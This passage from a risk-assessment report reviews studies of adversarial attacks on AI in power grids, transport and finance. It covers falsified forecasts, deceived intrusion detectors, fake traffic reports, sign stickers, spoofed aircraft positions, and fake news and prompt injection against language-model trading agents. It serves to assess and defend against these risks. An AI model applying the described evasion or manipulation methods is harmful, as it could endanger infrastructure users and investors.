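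They then assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the control centre's calculations, including the cost of reserves and the policy for cutting off customers. Even this attacker could cause an overload only by falsifying readings across a large part of the grid and also physically putting a line or transformer out of service. Chu and colleagues conclude that physical damage is conceivable but would take an extremely sophisticated attacker.

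This is the best evidence here that an undetectable attack isn't necessarily dangerous. It isn't conclusive, because the grid was simulated and the tests concerned overloaded lines, not voltage or frequency. The protection also depends on the operator keeping to N-1. After a storm has put several lines out of service, the outage that an attacker would otherwise have to cause may already have happened. An attack can also cause financial harm without overloading any lines. Chu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which false readings changed market prices or raised the cost of running the grid.

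### Forecasts and the price of electricity

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) reviews several studies that attacked forecasting models. Chen and colleagues found that black-box attacks on demand forecasts could seriously harm the forecasts and the operation of the power system. Ruan and colleagues altered wind and solar forecasts and found that using them to set generator output led to high costs and possible instability. Yang and colleagues found that wind forecasting models were especially vulnerable to attack at high wind speeds, when wind farms produce the most power.

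In their own experiment, Kortmann and Cramer tested how false price forecasts affect the electricity bill of a factory that uses demand response, which means shifting electricity use to cheaper hours. Their forecaster is a neural network with about 374,000 adjustable numbers. It predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power and from the previous day's prices. A scheduling program then decides how much power the factory should use in each hour. Kortmann and Cramer assumed that the attacker knew everything about the forecaster and could alter its inputs, and they simulated the results for November 2024.

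One attack was designed to make the forecast as wrong as possible. The other, the "mirror" attack, was designed to flip the day's prices around their average so that cheap hours looked expensive. The first attack caused forecasting errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factory more.

For example, a day might have only two electricity prices, €40 per megawatt-hour at noon and €80 in the evening. If an attack raises both forecasts by €100, the average error is €100, but noon still looks cheaper and the factory still buys then. If the attack swaps the two prices, the average error is only €40, but the factory buys in the evening and pays twice as much. The usual measures of forecasting accuracy are therefore a poor guide to the damage, so assessors have to check how the false forecast changes the decisions based on it.

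The size of the change made a large difference. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person looking at the input data could easily spot changes larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a quantity varies. They applied the mirror attack to models of four plants that use electricity to make metals or chemicals:

| Plant | Saving from demand response in the month | Saving lost to a change that is hard to notice | Saving lost to a change five times as large |
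|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

With the smaller change, every plant kept more than 90% of its saving. The hydrogen plant lost the most, €40,900, but that was only about half a percent of its electricity bill for the month. With the larger change, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a constant rate.

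In a separate test on a generic factory, they varied how much spare capacity the factory had for shifting its production. Factories with more flexibility lost more money, but under small attacks they lost about the same share of their savings as less flexible ones. The largest attack could wipe out the savings in winter but not in summer, when abundant solar power gives the day's prices a strong pattern that is difficult to reverse.

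The false prices could not push any of the plants beyond its physical limits, because the scheduling program treats maximum power, storage tank size and the rate at which production can change as fixed constraints. Prices affect only which of the permitted schedules it chooses. The same design would help with other AI components, since an attacker who can alter only the forecast could cause only harm that the constraints allow. For the battery in the earlier examples, a rule that keeps half the charge until 18:00 would limit the damage from a false forecast, but it would also cost money on days when the forecast was right.

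The experiment favours the attacker by assuming full knowledge of the forecaster, which a real attacker would rarely have. It may also understate the harm, because Kortmann and Cramer point out that the mirror attack is quite simple and that one designed around a factory's schedule might cost the factory more. They set the limit on what a person would notice by looking at graphs themselves, and didn't test it on operators. An automatic detector might catch smaller changes.

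The experiment also models each plant separately and treats the real market price as fixed. If many plants bought the same false forecast, they might all move their demand to the same hour. Zografopoulos and colleagues raise a similar concern about data centres that adjust their computing to the price of electricity, since anyone who can influence the price signal gains some control over a very large load. They report that in 2024 a grid lost about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load almost instantly in an unplanned event, equal to the load of fifteen hydrogen plants of the size in the simulation. Factories that buy power a day ahead would probably disrupt the grid less, because the operator could see the unusual purchases before the power began to flow.

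### A model that judges voltage stability

If the voltage on a grid does not recover within seconds of a short circuit, the operator may have to disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. This leaves little time for a detailed calculation, so researchers have turned to trained models.

Li and colleagues attacked their model for predicting voltage recovery on a standard simulated grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. The model, a neural network that includes a small simulated quantum circuit, was right more than 99% of the time on unaltered data. The attacker had either full or limited knowledge of the model and could alter voltage readings by 1% to 5% of their normal value. Li and colleagues say that changes in this range are within the instruments' normal error, which is more plausible for 1% than for 5%, or about 17 kilovolts on a 345-kilovolt line.

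The model's accuracy fell sharply as the changes to its readings grew. Under one method, in which the attacker had limited knowledge, accuracy levelled off at around 20%. Guessing at random between the model's two possible answers, "stable" and "unstable", would give about 50%, so the attack had reversed most of the answers. Two other methods lowered accuracy further. When Li and colleagues retrained the model on a mixture of normal and altered readings, its accuracy under attack rose to about 95%.

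Both figures call for some caution. Li and colleagues started with 2,040 simulated cases, but 1,150 were too ambiguous to label using clear rules, so another algorithm labelled them. They then used a further model to generate most of the 10,000 cases in the final dataset. The 95% figure also comes from attacks made with the same three methods used to create the training examples. Attacks made with a different method might succeed more often against the retrained model.

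The simulation stops once the model labels the grid "stable" or "unstable". In the system that Li and colleagues propose, an "unstable" result immediately starts emergency measures, which makes it closed-loop AI. A false "unstable" could cut off customers unnecessarily, and a false "stable" could delay measures that the grid needs. The experiment shows that the model is easy to deceive once an attacker controls its inputs. It doesn't show how severe the consequences would be, because it doesn't measure how many megawatts would be lost in either case or how often another safeguard would act first.

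### Intrusion detectors in a process plant

For the most realistic experiment, reported in *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a small physical system that mixes liquids, with a commercial programmable logic controller, an industrial network and a firewall. Five kinds of neural network monitored the system for signs of an intruder. The attacker was an AI program that had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It tried to disturb the process in small ways that would gradually wear out equipment and spoil the product without setting off the detectors.

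Pasikhani and colleagues measured the effect on recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches. When the attacker knew nothing about the detectors, recall fell by between 17% and 28%, depending on the detector. With partial knowledge it fell by between 29% and 69%, and with full knowledge by up to 99.95%. A detector that had caught 95 of every 100 attacks would catch about 68 in the worst case with no knowledge, and almost none in the worst case with full knowledge. Keeping a detector's details secret therefore has some value, but losing up to 28% of its recall is still serious.

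The false output here is a missing alarm, which does no harm directly but gives the attacker more time to do harm by other means. The harm in this experiment was slow, and a quality test on the finished mixture or a routine valve inspection might reveal it. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the approach to work best in processes such as blending, dosing and filtration, where normal variation hides small disturbances. Safety systems and fast-moving machinery are harder targets because even a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable.

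The paper presents its results as relevant to water treatment, which does involve mixing liquids. But a full treatment works also has storage tanks, laboratory tests and staff who know how the water normally behaves. Pasikhani and colleagues also make the large assumption that the attacker is already inside the part of the network that connects the controller to the equipment. They left out detectors that check readings against physical rules, such as whether the level in a tank matches the flow into it, which might have caught disturbances that the neural networks missed.

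### Learned controllers

A controller that learns by trial and error can be attacked in a different way, because each decision it makes changes the situation in which it makes the next. Pasikhani and colleagues describe research on such programs in general, in which the attacker interferes only at a few critical moments or gradually steers the program towards a harmful state. If a learned controller ran the battery from the earlier examples, one false reading at 15:00 might be enough to make it start discharging, and correct readings at 18:00 would come too late to refill the battery.

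We have less evidence about how this would work on a grid. Pasikhani and colleagues review several power-grid studies that use reinforcement learning, but in those studies the learning program is the attacker. It learns, for example, to disturb the automatic system that keeps a grid's frequency steady. The experiments ran in simulation, and they provide more evidence about how AI might help an attacker than about how easily someone could deceive a learned controller.

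### What carries over to real equipment

Nearly all of these experiments assume the attacker has already gained access, which is the hardest part of a real attack. The attacker can alter the readings or forecast inputs, and often has a complete copy of the model. The results therefore give the chance of success only for someone who already has that access. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 200 chance each year of gaining access, and the attack then causes a false output 90% of the time. The yearly chance of a false output is 0.005 × 0.9, or 0.45%. An assessor who used the experiment's 90% as the yearly risk would overstate it two hundredfold.

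The grid simulations also end too early to show physical harm. They leave out the people in the control room and the protection relays, which disconnect equipment when current or voltage passes a limit. Such omissions can change the result. When Chu and colleagues made the dispatch software more realistic, the predicted overloads disappeared. But adding relays wouldn't always make the outcome milder, because a relay that disconnects a line to protect it from damage also shifts that line's power onto neighbouring lines.

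Idealised simulations can also make defences look better than they are. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, detectors tested only in simplified grid models often fail under real protection logic, measurement noise and communication delays. This should reduce confidence in figures such as the 95% accuracy after retraining, just as the work on N-1 should reduce confidence in predictions of overloaded lines. The sizes of these two corrections are unknown, so we can't safely assume that they cancel out.

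Real grids are also losing inertia, the stored motion that slows any change in frequency, as solar panels, wind turbines and batteries replace the heavy spinning generators of conventional power stations. These newer sources connect through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on software. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that lower inertia narrows the margin for error and leaves less time to respond. The N-1 result concerns how much power each line can carry, so it is less reassuring about a disturbance that unfolds in seconds.

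Researchers can't responsibly attack a live grid, but they can get closer with hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real controllers and relays to a grid simulated in real time. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that results from such tests carry over to practice far more reliably. For the battery, researchers would feed a false forecast to the actual controller, with real relays attached and a dispatcher watching the screen. They could then measure how many megawatts were missing at 18:00, how long the shortfall lasted, and whether anyone had to lose power. Estimating severity requires these measurements, which can't be derived from a model's accuracy under attack.

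## What have tests on rail, road and air transport shown?

In transport, a false instruction can cause a collision or a delay. The conventional equipment around the AI largely determines which is possible, and railways have more of this equipment than roads do.

### How railways keep trains apart

An interlocking is the logic that controls the signals and points (the movable rails that switch trains between tracks) at a station or junction. Before a signal can turn green, the interlocking checks that the points have locked in position, that no other train has a conflicting route, and that the track ahead is empty. If a dispatcher requests two routes that cross, the interlocking allows only one.

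Automatic train protection guards against a driver who misses a signal. A computer on the train receives the speed limit and the distance the train may travel, calculates the latest point at which braking must begin, and applies the brakes if the driver or the driving software hasn't done so by then. If the computer loses contact with the signalling, the train normally stops. Not every line has this equipment.

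Both systems are built to keep trains away from other trains. They generally can't detect a fallen tree or a person on the track, and a car stuck on a level crossing is visible to them only if the crossing has its own detector. The main uses of AI on railways therefore carry very different risks:

| Use of AI | Possible false output | What may still prevent harm | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
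| Obstacle detection | A blocked track appears clear | A driver, if there is one; a detector at a crossing | Collision with the obstacle |
| Obstacle detection | A clear track appears blocked | Staff who check the track | Stopped trains |
| Reading signals by camera | A red signal appears green | Automatic train protection, where fitted | Collision between trains |
| Timetable and dispatch | Trains run in a bad order or request conflicting routes | The interlocking | Delay, or a blocked network |
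| Fault prediction | A worn wheel or rail appears healthy | Routine inspection | Derailment, perhaps weeks later |

An attacker who corrupts a dispatch program could hold an express behind a freight train, or fill a station until no platform is free. The attacker could not use the program to send two trains onto the same stretch of track, because the interlocking would block the second request. This safeguard works only if the AI is not part of the interlocking or the train protection system. If a learned model estimated a train's position for that system, a false estimate could cause a collision.

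### Cameras on driverless trains

Many driverless metros have little need for obstacle detection because fences and platform doors keep people off the track. A driverless train on an open line has to watch the track. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) lists the tasks involved, including finding blocked tracks and reading signals, and reports that the leading systems rely mainly on cameras and machine learning. The paper describes its benchmark as the first set of standard tests for this kind of railway vision, so the field is still young.

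How much harm an attack on such a camera could do depends on the train's braking distance. Suppose a train brakes at 0.7 m/s² and its camera can recognise a car on the track from 400 metres. At 60 km/h the train needs about 200 metres to stop, so a working camera prevents a collision and an attack that hides the car causes one. At 160 km/h it needs about 1,400 metres. Even with a perfect camera it would hit the car at about 135 km/h, so the attack makes a bad collision only somewhat worse. *RailVQA* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing obstacle detectors often fail to connect camera images with the limits on how a train can move.

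The software also has to identify which rails the train will follow before it can determine whether an object is in the way. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used two black-box methods to attack models that find the track in *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances*. When they combined the attacks with simulated natural disturbances to the image, recall (here the share of tracks the model finds) fell by an average of 90% with one method and 62% with the other.

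Those figures don't separate the effect of the attack from that of the weather. Ordinary disturbances may cause serious errors by themselves, and *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) describes a way to search for combinations of them that make a track-recognition network fail. Recall also doesn't show whether a train would stop or carry on once its system failed to detect the rails, which matters more for severity than how far recall fell.

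### Traffic signals that learn

Adaptive traffic signals adjust their timing to the traffic. In the newest designs, a controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses which directions get a green light, and vehicles may report their presence to it by radio. A driver who sends false reports can make a queue look longer than it is.

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, which has 30 junctions with signals. Thirty of the vehicles colluded, and each could report itself as up to ten vehicles. They had no information about how the signal controllers worked, but learned by trial and error when to send false reports. Their average wait fell from about 15 seconds to just over 1 second. The other vehicles' average wait rose from about 25 to 41 seconds, which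 lengthened their journeys by 13%. The effect on the other vehicles varied a lot depending on which 30 colluded.

Learning when to lie added little. When the 30 vehicles each claimed to be ten vehicles every time, they waited about 2 seconds and the others waited about 38. The learning also took thousands of simulated runs, and Qu and colleagues estimate that even 1,000 runs would take at least a year on real roads.

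Five years later, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) tested a much more limited attacker in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*. In their simulation of one real junction in Cologne, the attacker could see only one of the four approaches and could interfere only by falsely reporting extra vehicles in the queue there. The attacker trained a rough copy of the controller by watching which lights turned green, and used it to choose the false reports.

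| Situation at the Cologne junction | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Learned controller, no attack | 5.3 seconds |
| Up to 10 imaginary vehicles in each of two lanes | 15.4 seconds |
| Up to 20 imaginary vehicles in each of two lanes | 27.2 seconds |
| Conventional signals on a fixed timetable, no attack | 38.9 seconds |

With up to ten imaginary vehicles in each lane, drivers on the attacker's approach waited slightly less than before, while the average wait on the other three approaches rose from about 3 to 15 seconds. The controller gave the attacker's approach 66% of the green time instead of 46%. Saleh and colleagues trained five controllers separately, and all were vulnerable, but their average wait under the same attack was 11.9 seconds, so the controller in the table was a relatively easy target.

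An attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always reported the longest queue allowed did at least as much damage as one with a copy of the controller. This supports the sceptical view that attacking the model is often unnecessary, because the weak point is the unverified report. The same false reports would presumably work against a simple rule that gives green to the longest queue, and Saleh and colleagues list earlier work by other researchers that used false vehicle reports against a controller with no reinforcement learning.

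Even the larger attack left drivers better off than the fixed timetable did. That comparison makes the learned controller look better than it is if the timetable was badly tuned, and a controller responding to false reports across a whole district might do worse than one at a single junction. The attack could hold up an ambulance, but it could not cause a crash by turning every light green, because the controller could choose only from eight combinations of lights that never give green to conflicting traffic.

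### Road signs in the laboratory and on the road

Attacks on vehicle cameras have a longer history. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) showed that markings made to look like graffiti could make a model misread a stop sign from various distances and angles, in a laboratory and from a moving car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial system in real driving conditions, and claimed to be the first to do so.

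Attacks were much less successful when Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera, including the graffiti-like one, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. In tests by their inventors, these methods had succeeded 51.6% of the time, on average, on AI models other than those used to design them. On the commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of method, sign and car had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.7%.

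The other two combinations worked every time, both against one car's recognition of stop signs. One of them used a method with a reported success rate of only 18.9% on unfamiliar models, while the method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never worked on any of the cars. Laboratory rankings were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on a particular product, and a low average success rate does not mean that every car is safe.

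Part of the difference probably arises because the original researchers designed the stickers using substitute models. They had mostly tested them on other academic models, which may resemble one another more than they resemble a carmaker's product.

Results also depend on how researchers count success. Earlier papers usually counted the share of camera images in which the attack worked. But if the car stores signs in memory, detecting a sign once before reaching it is enough for the driver or driving system. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

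Slow tests could make hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic, because a slower car has more chances to recognise a sign. The tests began about 50 metres from the stop sign and ran at 5 mph for safety. Suppose the car gets one independent chance each second to recognise the sign, and a sticker hides the sign 90% of the time. At 5 mph the car gets about 22 chances, and the sticker has to work every time, so the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.9²², or about 10%. At 25 mph the car gets only about four chances, and the attack succeeds about 66% of the time. Real camera images are not independent in this way, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

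Memory makes attacks that use fake signs more effective, the opposite of its effect on attacks that hide real ones. If a fake sign has only a 10% chance of fooling the same car at each opportunity, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 opportunities, and the car then remembers it. The tests on commercial cars covered only hidden signs, so their reassuring average doesn't apply to fake ones.

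Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that was fooled had it and the car without it was never fooled. Each combination also had only three runs. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so three failures for one combination prove little, although the same result in 28 combinations is much stronger evidence. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts each brand's total sales, which assumes that one model can represent a whole brand.

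The tests measured whether the car's display showed the right sign, not whether the car crashed. A driver who can see the stop sign may ignore a blank display. A driverless car has no driver to catch the error, although its map might include the sign.

### False aircraft positions

Air traffic controllers once relied on ground radar to locate aircraft. They now also use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which each aircraft works out its own position and broadcasts it. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) describes this as a move from independent surveillance to surveillance that depends on the aircraft's cooperation. ADS-B has no built-in way to check who sent a message or whether someone altered it, so an attacker can make a fake aircraft appear on a controller's screen or show a real one in the wrong place.

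Researchers have trained models to detect the false messages. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) covers attackers on the ground and in aircraft, and describes radio trials in a shielded chamber. Gradual attacks are the hardest to detect because they change an aircraft's reported altitude or speed a little at a time, so every message looks plausible.

In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) compared two detectors for use on the ground. They trained both first on normal flights and then on flights with falsified messages. They scored the detectors on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. One scored 98.9% but took 7.26 seconds to respond, and the other scored 94.3% and took 2.1 seconds. In those times, an airliner flying at 250 metres per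 second covers about 1.8 and 0.5 kilometres respectively. Ngamboé and colleagues note that the slower detector keeps pace with radar, which updates every 5 to 12 seconds, but may be too slow for urgent decisions.

A detector that scores well in tests can also raise many false alarms in service, where attacks are rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of genuine flights, a control centre that handles 10,000 flights a day gets about 100 false alarms daily and perhaps no attacks. Controllers might then learn to ignore the alarms. If the detector misses an attack, radar may still show that the reported position is false before a controller acts on it.

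AI that chooses an aircraft's course could cause a collision more directly. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to steer one aircraft past others in a simple two-dimensional simulation. With ten other aircraft and no attack, their best version had a collision or near miss in 2.0% of cases, compared with 15.0% for a standard version. Either rate would be intolerable in real aviation, so this was an early experiment rather than a test of a usable product.

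They then altered the program's observations slightly. Attacking 25% of the time, at the moments when a wrong move mattered most, caused as many collisions as attacking constantly. The best version of the program was also the most vulnerable to this, apparently because the attacker could use its accurate estimates of danger to time the attacks. The attacker needed access to the program to read those estimates. At the Cologne junction, however, a rule that attacked only at supposedly critical moments acted 4% of the time and barely changed the average wait.

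### Where a vehicle can safely stop

Railway equipment can respond to missing or contradictory information by stopping the train, because a stopped train can usually wait safely until staff find out what went wrong. A car can stop too, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway puts it at risk from the vehicles behind. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, and it has to land before its fuel runs out.

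The same false instruction can therefore differ greatly in severity between trains, cars and aircraft. If an attack makes a clear path appear blocked, a train stops and its passengers arrive late, a car brakes hard and may cause a crash, and an aircraft has to turn, climb or descend, which could take it towards another aircraft. Delays in the air can also be dangerous. When Wang, Yang and colleagues designed attacks only to keep an aircraft from reaching its destination, collisions also increased because it spent longer among other aircraft. Controllers can hold departing flights on the ground, but every aircraft already in the air still needs a correct position and a place to land.

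Stopping trains also does harm. If an attacker halts 200 trains with 500 passengers each for two hours, the passengers lose 200,000 hours in total, and a train stuck in a hot tunnel may have to be evacuated. A fallback can even do more harm than the attack. At the Cologne junction, switching to the fixed timetable would have raised the average wait from 27.2 to 38.9 seconds.

Being able to stop safely also helps only if something triggers the stop. A false warning from a driverless train's camera triggers it automatically, but a missed obstacle does not. An assessor should therefore grade the two errors separately, treating a false warning as a delay and a missed obstacle as a possible collision at whatever speed the line allows.

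## What could manipulated AI do to financial networks?

A trade or payment is an entry in a record, so the people who keep the record can sometimes reverse a false one, whereas nobody can take back a false instruction that has already moved a train or a valve. The severity of a false financial instruction therefore depends largely on how much money moves before anyone notices and on whether the rules allow it to be returned.

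### Where AI acts on its own

Payment and settlement systems transfer money between banks and exchange shares for cash. Stock exchanges match buyers with sellers. The core of both is mostly software that follows fixed rules. The firms that use these systems rely more on machine-learning models to make decisions.

| Layer | What AI may do without a person's approval | False instruction | Ways to undo it |
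|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and settlement systems | Little in the core; some monitoring for unusual activity | Hold back a genuine payment | Send it late; a settled payment is normally final |
| Exchanges | Little in the matching of orders; some surveillance | Halt trading needlessly, or ignore manipulation | Reopen the market; cancel some trades |
| Trading firms | Predict prices and place orders | Buy or sell | Trade back at the new price, unless the exchange cancels |
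| Fraud models | Release or block payments | Release a fraudulent payment, or block a genuine one | Card payments are often reversible; instant transfers seldom are |
| Credit models | Approve or refuse small loans | Lend to someone who won't repay | Very few once the borrower has the money |

Fraud models are the clearest case of closed-loop AI in financial networks, because a person can't review every card payment while the customer waits. A thief can also learn about such a model from outside, since every approved or refused payment reveals one of its outputs.

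Blocking genuine payments could affect far more people than letting a fraudulent one through, which usually costs one bank or customer a limited sum. If a bank handles 10 million payments a day and an attacker causes its fraud model to block an extra 2% of them, staff would have 200,000 more payments to review, which would take almost 17,000 hours at five minutes each. The bank could switch the model off, but it would then have to accept more fraud until it had a replacement.

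Automated trading is decades old, but small investors have only recently been able to let a language model manage their accounts. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood began testing a service in 2026 that lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and that two other brokers followed.

### Small changes to orders and prices

An exchange's order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a share at each price. Many trading models use it to predict the next price movement. Anyone with a trading account can change the order book by placing an order, so an attacker can alter the models' input without breaking into anything.

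Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested this with recorded 2019 order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Their models used 60 seconds of data to predict whether the price ten seconds later would be higher, lower or about the same. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A trading firm can profit from an advantage this small if it trades often enough.

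The attacker added orders to the book without changing the listed prices. The accuracy of one model for Ford stock fell by 29 percentage points, to about 7%. The extra orders made up 0.4% of the shares on offer and would have cost about $24,000 if they had all gone through. Few did, so the attacker's average cost was under a dollar. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered the same model's accuracy by only about 3 points.

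But this attacker knew the model, the correct answer and the next minute's orders, which nobody in a real market could know. So Goldblum and colleagues also prepared fixed sequences of orders and tested them on new data. These fooled the Ford models in 9.5% to 40% of the cases the models would otherwise have got right. That range includes sequences prepared using a different model. Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded, so the attacker could make only coarse changes.

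The successful sequences resembled spoofing, in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of supply or demand and often cancels them before they go through. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010. The attack is partly an automated version of this old fraud, though Goldblum and colleagues suspect regulators would find it harder to spot.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker control of the price feed that a broker sends to its customers. The study's three models used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and were right about two-thirds of the time. The attacker used data from three trading days to prepare one fixed pattern of price changes for each model, then added it to prices from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the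 share price, or 27 cents on a $1,100 share.

With the pattern added, the models predicted a price rise more than 92% of the time, although the price rose in only half of the test cases. The 92% includes cases in which the models would have predicted a rise without the pattern. The pattern scored about 40% to 44% on a measure of misclassification, compared with 16% to 18% for random noise of the same size. A pattern made for one model also worked on the other two, but all three shared the code that prepared their inputs, so this is weak evidence that a pattern would work across unrelated firms' models.

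Defending one model by retraining it on altered examples reduced the attack's success rate to around 70%, but also lowered the model's accuracy on genuine data from almost 70% to just under 60%. A trader could expose the false prices by comparing feeds from several brokers, but would have to pay for each feed and allow for small timing differences between them.

Neither study measured how much money a trading firm would lose, and a wrong prediction leads to an order only if the firm's trading rules trigger one. Someone who controls a broker's systems may have simpler ways to steal. The order-book attack is more relevant to a risk assessment because the public can affect the model's input.

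### Trading agents that read the news

An agent built on a language model can also read news and social media, so an attacker may be able to influence it just by publishing false information. Wang and Saxena tested this in about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. They counted an attack as successful if it changed what the agent bought or sold, or how much.

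Fabricated news changed 62% of the trading agent's decisions, compared with 14% for prompt injection. A trading agent is supposed to act on news of events such as an arrest, so a false report doesn't have to override its instructions. No decision changed in 150 control runs without false text. GPT-5, a more capable model, still changed its decision in 45% of tests using five of the strongest attacks.

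The financial effects were much smaller than those percentages suggest. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading with $10,000 of the customer's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single false news item raised the final balance by an average of $30 or $125, depending on whether the news was good or bad. Repeated bad news cost the customer an average of $309. Repeated good news earned the customer an average of $1,309, largely because one stock rose sharply.

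In other tests too, attacks changed many decisions but caused small financial losses on average. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated cooperating agents trading Bitcoin and four large technology stocks in the first quarter of 2026. When the attacker tampered with a tenth of the news or social-media posts, 19% to 30% of the decisions open to attack changed to the one the attacker wanted. Tampering with the input of the agent that made the final decision raised this to 95% to 99%. Yet the median effect of a successful change on a $100,000 portfolio was zero, and the average loss per attempt was $43.

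In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) fed hostile posts about Apple to simulated trading agents for one month. A single agent's return fell by 5 to 6 percentage points. The return of a group of agents with separate roles fell by 0.6 to 4.4 points, depending on how many of the posts were false. The test covered only one stock for one month, so it doesn't establish that groups are generally safer.

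False account records caused the largest loss when Yan, Mei and colleagues tested trading agents in *TradeTrap* (2025). Each agent had $5,000 to trade about 100 stocks over one simulated month, with no fees. Fake news reduced one agent's return from 11.59% to 5.26%. Another agent received false records showing that it always held a certain stock. It kept selling shares it didn't own, a bet that the price would fall, and lost 61% of its money when the price rose. The same kind of tampering raised a different agent's return from 7.81% to 9.83%, because false records showing no holdings led it to keep buying in a rising market. Profit over a single month is therefore a poor test of whether an agent is under attack.

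All of these agents traded against recorded prices, so their orders could not move the market or cause other traders to react. The tests are therefore better evidence about losses to one account than about financial stability. Wang and Saxena found that each false item could cause an order of about $16,000. If 100,000 such agents read the same item and reacted the same way, their orders would total $1.6 billion, but nobody has shown that so many similar agents exist.

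### Three fast failures

Three past events show how quickly automated markets can go wrong, although none involved an attack on modern AI.

On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, an investment firm used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of US stock index futures, contracts tied to the value of a group of shares. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. According to a joint report by two US regulators, fast traders then passed the contracts back and forth, which increased the volume and so sped up the selling. Share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly.

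The flash crash shows how ordinary algorithms can amplify one another's effects, but it isn't evidence that deceiving a learned model would cause a crash. The crash also wasn't purely accidental, because a trader in London later pleaded guilty to spoofing in the same futures market. How much he contributed is still disputed.

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. While handling 212 customer orders, the old code on that server sent out millions of unwanted orders. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The incident is good evidence of how much one firm can lose when software has authority to trade and its limits fail, but not of how likely an attacker is to cause such a failure. The loss fell mainly on Knight, which soon needed a rescue, while many of the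 traders on the other side made money.

On 23 April 2013, attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes once the news agency and the White House denied the report.

The $136 billion was a temporary fall in the total value of the shares, so investors who kept theirs lost nothing. Someone who sold $10,000 of shares at the bottom, when prices were down about 1%, lost about $100. The tweet is the closest precedent for the fake-news experiments, but people also read it, and their reactions can't be separated from those of software in the price record.

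### Halts, limits and cancelled trades

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally halts the whole market for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Separate rules pause individual stocks for five minutes after a sharp move. These pauses give people time to find out what happened and place sensible orders. The false tweet moved the market too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

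Position limits cap how much a firm or account can hold or owe. They would have helped in *TradeTrap*, where one agent lost 61% with positions that averaged more than six times its capital. But the limits would have had to use the exchange's own record of trades, because the agent's account records were false.

Exchanges can also cancel trades, but usually only those made at prices far from the market's recent level. After the flash crash they cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before it, so a sale at half the earlier price stood. Knight's faulty orders affected 154 stocks, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six. Cancellation would not help against a 0.02% change in a price feed, because the resulting trades would look normal.

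Shared models and suppliers weaken all three protections. A pause works because some traders come back with a different view, but firms whose models read the same false report may resume selling. Limits apply to each firm separately, so 50 firms that each stay within a $100 million limit could sell $5 billion in total. If they all sell at prices that look reasonable, there may be no obvious errors to cancel.

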